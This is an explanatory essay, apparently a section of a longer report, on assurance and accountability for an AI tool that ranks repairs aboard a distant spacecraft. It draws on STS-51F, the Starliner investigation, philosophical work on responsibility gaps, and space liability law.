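An oversensitive monitor would make the tool useless. Suppose it checks 40 readings every hour, and each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alert. The crew would lose the tool about once a day. Requiring two alerts in a row from the same reading would cut this to about once every three years if the errors were independent, but would delay a real warning by an hour. Checking every minute would shorten the delay, but readings taken a minute apart are likely to share an error.

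### Records and practice

Investigators will need to reconstruct what the tool did and what the crew saw. For each task order, the record should include the readings, the version of every component, the output, the monitor's result, the exact display, the crew's choice and the eventual outcome. It should also include refusals and the occasions when the crew ignored the tool, because a record of accepted advice alone would make the tool look better than it is. All entries need a common clock, since even NASA's published times for the 2015 ammonia alarm differ by more than an hour. A copy should go to Earth regularly and another to a separate computer on board, in case the fault destroys the original.

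The crew also has to keep practising without the tool. Once a month, they could prioritise a set of simulated repairs on paper and compare their time with their pre-launch time. If they took 12 minutes before launch and now take 25, they can no longer rely on the paper method for a fault that needs a decision within 20 minutes. They would then need more practice, or a simpler fallback for urgent faults. The results belong in the assurance case because the claim that the crew can work without the tool depends on their current skill.

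### When evidence lapses

A change rarely invalidates the whole case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes methods that identify which parts an update or a persistent alert affects, so that engineers can renew that evidence first. For the repair tool, the main changes would have these effects:

| Change | Evidence that lapses | Evidence that usually survives |
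|---|---|---|
| New or compressed model | Calibration, test orders, the monitor's limits and the crew's joint error rate | Tests of the independent fallback, and the crew's results on paper |
| New procedure or instructions to a language model | Answers that use the text, and repair times if the steps have changed | Tests of a separate estimator that reads only telemetry |
| Worn, repaired or replaced equipment | Estimates of time to effect, repair times and the tested range | Proof that the software is unchanged, and tests of its sorting code |
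| An ill or injured crew member | Repair times, who can do which task, and perhaps the trial results | Calibration for faults that don't depend on the crew |

Equipment changes are the easiest to overlook because they can happen without anyone touching the software. A scrubber that ages faster than expected can slowly invalidate the timing claim even though every file still matches its fingerprint. The case should therefore name conditions that trigger a re-evaluation, such as a filter reaching a certain age. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running AI systems, describes work in which operational monitoring can start one automatically.

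### Updates far from Earth

A distant crew should treat an update as a new tool that might be worse than the old one. Suppose engineers find a flaw that affects 1 fault in 500 and train a new model to remove it. They test it on 300 independent cases that the old model got right, and it gets them all right too. It could still fail on up to about 1 per cent of such cases, five times the rate of the flaw it removes, so the test can't show that the update makes the crew safer.

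It may be safer to leave the model unchanged and add a simple rule that makes the tool decline to assess the affected kind of fault. Engineers can read and test such a rule directly. As long as the rule recognises the right faults, the crew loses the tool's help with 1 fault in 500, and the existing evidence still applies to the rest.

If the crew does need a new model, engineers should first install it on an identical computer on Earth, rerun every old case and send the crew a list of the answers that changed. The crew can then run it in shadow use while continuing to rely on the old version. During weeks without faults, they can see whether the new version runs properly and raises false alerts, but perhaps not how it handles real faults, so they should also test both versions on simulated faults. Switching to the new version should require the crew's consent and should never happen during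 a repair.

The old version should remain on board so that it can be restored without help from Earth. The crew should also avoid installing a new version shortly before the Sun blocks contact for nearly two weeks, because nobody on Earth could help if it failed.

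## Deciding who answers for an error

A tool can pass every review and still give advice that hurts someone. People will then ask who is responsible, but that question combines four others:

- What caused the error?
- Who had the duty to prevent it?
- Who, if anyone, deserves blame?
- Who pays for the harm?

The questions of what caused an error, who had a duty to guard against it, who is to blame and who pays can all have different answers. Suppose a sensor fails in a way nobody has seen before, and the tool ranks a scrubber repair too low as a result. The sensor caused the error, and a tester had the duty to check how the tool handles failed sensors. The tester may deserve no blame if they tried every kind of failure that engineers knew about. NASA might still have to pay if its contract with the builder assigns it the cost of such errors.

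### Who gives the orders

On the ISS, a flight director on the ground directs the mission and the station's commander carries it out. The crew's code of conduct, part of the US regulations in eCFR's *Space Flight*, makes the commander "solely accountable" to the flight director for completing the work. The commander must keep the flight director fully and accurately informed of the vehicle's configuration, and crew members need the flight director's permission to alter equipment unless immediate safety requires it. But the commander can change the crew's daily routine for urgent safety work without asking first. A commander who disagreed with a tool's task order could therefore move an urgent safety repair to the top and tell the flight director afterwards.

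A separate part of the regulations covers NASA's other missions and would presumably cover a NASA voyage to Mars. It gives the commander "absolute authority" to do whatever they judge necessary to keep the people on board safe. The commander answers to the flight director in normal conditions but not in an emergency.

Neither set of rules mentions software that gives advice. The tool has no authority, so a commander makes a decision whether they follow or reject the order it suggests for tasks. The commander was in charge either way, but may have had no way of knowing that the advice was wrong.

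### Who accepts the risk

An official has to accept the risk of using the tool long before the commander sees its advice. NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) makes one person, not a committee, accountable for each such decision. That person can delegate the work but not the accountability, and has to sign a record of the evidence, assumptions and reasons behind the decision.

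The technical authorities then give signed positions on whether the technical case is sound, whether the manager has the authority to accept the risk, and whether the risk is acceptable. If they disagree with the manager, the decision moves up one level. When a risk threatens people, the astronauts' official spokesperson and their supervisors must also consent on their behalf, but the rule doesn't require the astronauts themselves to sign.

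NASA's rules for accepting a risk also apply when a manager relaxes a safety requirement, cuts back promised tests or lets a flight proceed despite a known problem, even if the manager doesn't call it accepting a risk. If a builder had promised 59 test runs of each life-threatening case and wanted to stop at ten, someone would have to sign to accept the added risk.

When NASA takes delivery of a system, it also takes responsibility for the outstanding risks, including any that the builder had already accepted. NASA therefore can't defend itself by saying that the builder thought the risk was small. Whether the builder broke its contract is a separate question.

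A tool that runs on a NASA computer system may involve a second official, who authorises the system and is accountable for the risks it creates. That official and the mission's manager have to coordinate, so the tool's builder should find out early who they both are.

### A controller overrules the sensors on STS-51F

In July 1985 the Shuttle Challenger was climbing to orbit on mission STS-51F when its automatic controls shut down an engine that was probably working normally. Two sensors on each of the three engines measured the temperature at a fuel pump. If the readings passed a limit, the engine's controller, a small computer, shut the engine down to prevent an explosion.

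The sensors were thin platinum wires, and some had failed on earlier flights. The computer could recognise a broken sensor if its reading was impossible, and it rejected one of the centre engine's sensors for this reason. The other drifted to a reading that was too high but still believable. NASA's *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985) explains that a hot pump should also have changed the position of an oxidiser valve. The valve had not moved, and the engine's discharge pressures were normal.

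The times below come from that account, NASA's *STS 51-F National Space Transportation System Mission Report*, and an *Aviation Week* article that Crawford posted to an online newsgroup in *Abort to Orbit* (1985).

| Time after launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 min 31 s | One of the centre engine's sensors fails |
| 5 min 43 s | The other passes the limit, and the engine shuts down |
| 7 min | The Shuttle could now reach a landing site in Europe on one engine |
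| 8 min 12 s | A sensor fails on the right engine |
| 8 min 45 s | Mission Control tells the crew to switch off the automatic limits |
| 9 min 42 s | The two remaining engines shut down on schedule |

After the Shuttle lost its centre engine, the system automatically disabled the temperature limits on the other two, in case more sensors failed. At seven minutes Jenny Howard, the controller who monitored the engines, wanted the limits back on. About a minute later, the Shuttle reached the point where it could lose another engine and still drop its fuel tank safely. When one of the right engine's sensors failed and the other approached the limit, Howard called "limits to inhibit". Flight director Cleon Lacefield repeated the instruction, an astronaut in Mission Control radioed it, and the commander, Gordon Fullerton, flipped the switch.

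Howard wanted the limits on at seven minutes and off less than two minutes later because the cost of a needless shutdown had changed. With the limits on, a high reading shuts down the engine whether the reading is true or false. With them off, a true reading could mean an explosion. If an explosion would certainly kill the crew, they are safer with the limits off whenever the pump is less likely to be overheating than a shutdown is to kill them. Suppose the chance that the pump is overheating is 10 per cent. If a shutdown has a 5 per cent chance of killing the crew, the limits should stay on. If it has a 50 per cent chance, they should be off. (These percentages are invented.)

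Howard's call may not have saved the crew. Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it was very difficult to know whether the last sensor would have shut the engine down. The computer needed three high readings in a row, a second apart, followed by a logic test, before it would do so. Lacefield later said that Challenger could still have reached a "safe but tenuous" orbit on one engine, but that its 39-ton fuel tank would have fallen on populated parts of Europe. The override may therefore have protected people on the ground more than the crew, and it would have put the crew in greater danger if the pump really had been overheating.

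Failed sensors caused the shutdown, but NASA already knew that such sensors failed and planned to introduce a new type the following month. Someone had accepted the risk of flying with the old ones. Whether that person deserved blame depends on what the evidence showed before launch, not on Howard's success.

### What a distant crew would lack

The engine's computer compared temperatures with a limit. Howard also knew where the Shuttle could and couldn't land, which the computer could not take into account. She had a direct line to the flight director, and the team had rehearsed a very similar failure three days before. Even so, 33 seconds passed between the right engine's first sensor failure and the radio call.

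A crew 20 light-minutes from Earth would wait at least 40 minutes for the same call. The commander would have the authority to override the system without anyone else's approval, and could do so faster than a chain of four people. But Howard was watching one system, with specialists supporting her, while a commander might have to assess the sensor, choose the task order and do the repair.

A builder can give the crew some of what Howard had by displaying the sensor's record of past failures and a measurement that the tool doesn't use. Engineers can agree a flight rule that specifies which combination of readings justifies an override, and the crew can practise using it. If the ship has no second measurement, a commander who overrides the tool is mostly guessing, so NASA should not count the right to override as a safeguard.

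### When NASA and Boeing disagreed about Starliner

On STS-51F it was clear who could decide, but the investigation that NASA published in February 2026 found that this was much less clear during Starliner's crewed test flight in 2024.

Thrusters failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, and tests before those flights had shown that they might get hotter than engineers had qualified them for. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that NASA accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without resolving these problems, and that investigators thought the decision mischaracterised how severe the danger was. Five thrusters then failed on the way to the ISS.

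The investigators identified three root causes, none of which was a broken part. NASA's hands-off contract had left the agency without enough knowledge of the vehicle. Boeing's systems engineering was inadequate, so the thrusters operated outside their qualified range. NASA also accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry crews.

For months afterwards, NASA and Boeing argued about whether the two astronauts should come home in the capsule. Some people the investigators interviewed felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever has to prove their case loses. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty. A thruster in its crew module failed on the way down, leaving one backup, and losing that too would have been fatal to a crew.

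NASA already required one person to accept each risk, but the rule did not prevent confusion over responsibility. SpaceQ (2026) lists overlapping roles between two NASA programmes and Boeing among the findings. Gizmodo reports that Charlie Precourt, a former Shuttle commander on NASA's safety panel, said NASA's failure to declare a mishap during the flight contributed to an excessive period in which it was unclear who owned the risk and who could decide. NASA classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, about 20 months after launch.

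The four questions have different answers here too. Engineers were still investigating the technical cause when the report came out, though they suspected that oxidiser had vaporised and that a swollen Teflon part had restricted its flow. Both organisations had failed in their duties. On blame, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that leadership had failed "right up to the administrator of NASA", then Bill Nelson. But Isaacman gave few details of what accountability would mean in practice.

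NASA's safety panel found that using fixed-price contracts for vehicles still in development had blurred the roles of NASA and industry and weakened technical oversight (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems*, 2026). The panel also wants technical authorities to have guaranteed independence from cost and schedule pressure, and enough resources to do their work.

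NASA could repeat the mistake by buying access to a commercial AI model. It might know even less about the model's training than it knew about Starliner's thrusters, and would still have to accept the risk. The contract should therefore give NASA's reviewers the supplier's test records, including the failures. It should also put the burden of proof on the supplier and name one NASA official to settle disagreements between the two sides.

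### Whether anyone is to blame

Some philosophers think that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is responsible. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argues that neither the maker nor the operator of such a machine can predict its behaviour, even in principle, so it would be wrong to hold them responsible or liable. He concludes that society must either face a "responsibility gap" or stop using these machines, which he considers unrealistic.

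The argument is strongest for a tool that keeps learning in flight. A frozen tool can also give answers that nobody predicted, but testers can estimate how often it is wrong. An official who approves a tool that misranks, say, 2 per cent of repairs can't know which repairs those will be, but has knowingly exposed the crew to some wrong rankings and can answer for that choice.

One way to assign responsibility for an error is to trace it back to an earlier decision. A driver who falls asleep has no control over the car when it crashes, but we can still blame them for driving while exhausted. Tracing works only if the person could have foreseen that kind of harm. If an AI tool fails in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, perhaps nobody is to blame. People could still have a duty to investigate the error and compensate the victims.

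Contrary to Matthias, Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, because many people are responsible for the harm. The difficulty, he argues, is how to deal with so many of them. This seems closer to how NASA works. The Starliner investigation found many people partly answerable, from engineers at Boeing to NASA's leadership.

When many people share responsibility for an accident, the public may blame whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examined accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. In a moral crumple zone, according to a summary from EPIC, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technological system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver.

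A spacecraft commander is an obvious candidate for this role, because investigators could always point out that the commander had absolute authority and could have rejected the tool's advice. But among the students who had never seen a diagnostic aid fail, about a fifth followed its wrong diagnosis, even after a warning to check it. When many trained people make the same mistake, the tool's design or the training probably explains it better than one person's carelessness.

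Investigators can test whether it is fair to blame a commander for following wrong advice by putting other trained astronauts in a simulator with the same display, workload and time limit. If most of them follow the advice too, blaming the commander is unfair. If nearly all of them notice the error, criticism may be reasonable, though the commander may have been ill or short of sleep.

### What the law settles

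The law mostly settles who pays for harm, and the answer depends on who suffered it. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country that launches a spacecraft must pay for damage the spacecraft does on the ground, even if nobody was at fault. If it damages another country's spacecraft in space, that country has to show fault.

The convention gives a crew little protection because it excludes citizens of the launching country and any foreigners taking part in the spacecraft's operation. An American or Italian astronaut hurt because of a tool's advice on an American ship would have to seek compensation another way.

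**Agreements between space agencies.** The ISS partners have agreed not to sue each other for damage from the station's operations, and to extend this cross-waiver to their contractors. If bad advice from a NASA tool destroyed a Japanese pump, Japan would normally bear the loss. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, or claims by injured astronauts or their families. It applies only to the ISS programme, so the partners in a Mars mission would need their own.

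An astronaut who is a US civil servant can claim compensation for an injury at work but generally can't sue the government for it. The astronaut might still be able to sue the company that built the tool. The company could try to use a defence that the US Supreme Court set out in 1988 for military equipment. That defence protects a contractor that followed the government's detailed specifications and warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. Courts have disagreed about whether it covers civilian equipment. Either way, a contractor is in a better position if it has a written record of its warnings to NASA.

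US law lets companies fly private passengers in vehicles the government has not certified as safe. The company must tell passengers this in writing, describe the known hazards, explain that there may be unknown ones, and obtain written consent. If the company knows that its AI tool sometimes ranks urgent repairs too low, it would be wise to list this among the hazards. Consent to a risk doesn't by itself remove the right to sue, which also depends on any signed waivers and on state law. Florida and Texas, for example, protect spaceflight companies from many such claims, but not from claims of gross negligence.

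The European Union's new product liability directive explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The maker can also be liable for failing to supply a safety update that was within its control.

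It is unclear whether the directive could apply to a tool on a spacecraft. It would be hard to apply to software that NASA wrote for its own ship, because no company would have supplied it on the EU market. The case for applying it is much stronger if a European company sells the tool to a European operator and the advice injures a European astronaut. Unlike with American waivers, the maker can't avoid liability to that astronaut by contract. But a space agency couldn't use the directive to recover the cost of a ruined scrubber, since only individuals can claim and the directive doesn't cover property used exclusively for professional purposes.

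### A repair ranked too low

Suppose a ship on its way to Mars contains 300 cubic metres of air, 100 in the living module and 200 in the storage module. On day 90 the crew closes the hatch to the storage module to keep out dust. On day 97 the scrubber fails with all four astronauts in the living module. Nobody has updated the tool's model of the cabin, so it calculates as if their carbon dioxide were spreading through all 300 cubic metres. It estimates nine hours until the carbon dioxide affects them, when the true figure is three.

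The crew also has to repair a water pump within six hours. Each repair takes two hours, and only one astronaut can do them. The tool puts the pump first, so the scrubber repair ends at hour four, an hour too late, and two astronauts fall ill. If the astronaut had repaired the scrubber first, it would have been ready at hour two and the pump at hour four, both in time.

The outdated model caused the error, but investigators still have to find out why it didn't show the hatch as closed, because each possible reason involves a different failure of duty. The commander may never have reported the closure, or a controller may have received the report and not passed it on. The data owner, who maintains the cabin model, may have received the report and done nothing. Or the data owner may have sent a corrected file that the ship's computer never loaded.

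Other people could have prevented the harm whichever of these happened. The developer could have connected the tool to a sensor on the hatch. A tester could have changed the simulated cabin without telling the tool. The official who approved the tool could have noticed that its estimates relied on an accurate cabin model and asked who would keep it accurate. NASA should assign such duties before launch:

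| Role | Duty | Record that would show whether they met it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Make the tool compare its cabin model with the ship's sensors, and warn the crew if they disagree or the model is old | The design, and a test in which the warning appears |
| Data owner | Correct the model within an agreed time of each report, and check that the ship has loaded it | A dated log of changes, with the ship's confirmations |
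| Tester | Run cases in which the cabin has changed but the model has not | The test plan and every result, including failures |
| Approving official | Accept the remaining risk, and set dates for reviewing the assumption that the model is current | A signed decision, the technical authorities' positions and the results of each review |
| Controller | Pass on reports of changes, and tell the crew which ones the model doesn't yet include | Console logs that show when each report arrived and left |
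| Commander | Report changes to the ship, and check the tool's main assumptions when there is time | Messages to Earth, the exact display the crew saw, and the reason for the choice |

Suppose the records show that the commander reported the closed hatch the same day and the controller forwarded the message an hour later. The data owner was on leave, and no manager had appointed a deputy. Nobody did the data owner's job, and the manager who should have arranged cover probably deserves more of the blame than the data owner.

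Whether it is fair to blame the commander would depend largely on what the display showed. If it showed only "nine hours", the commander had little chance of noticing the mistake. If it also showed "300 cubic metres, hatch open", someone who had closed that hatch a week earlier might have caught it. Investigators could run the simulator test to find out how many others would catch it.

None of this settles who pays. The two sick astronauts might have different rights if one is a NASA employee and the other a European whose agency bought the tool from a company in Germany. In the European's case, it could matter who maintained the cabin model. If the company supplied the updates, a missing update was within its control. If NASA supplied them, the company could argue that its product was sound and that NASA had given the tool the wrong data.

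NASA could also make the error less likely by letting the crew enter the hatch's position directly, so that the information no longer has to pass through a controller and a data owner on Earth. But the commander would then be the only person who could forget to update the model, and the easiest one to blame. A hatch sensor or a second crew member should therefore check the entry.
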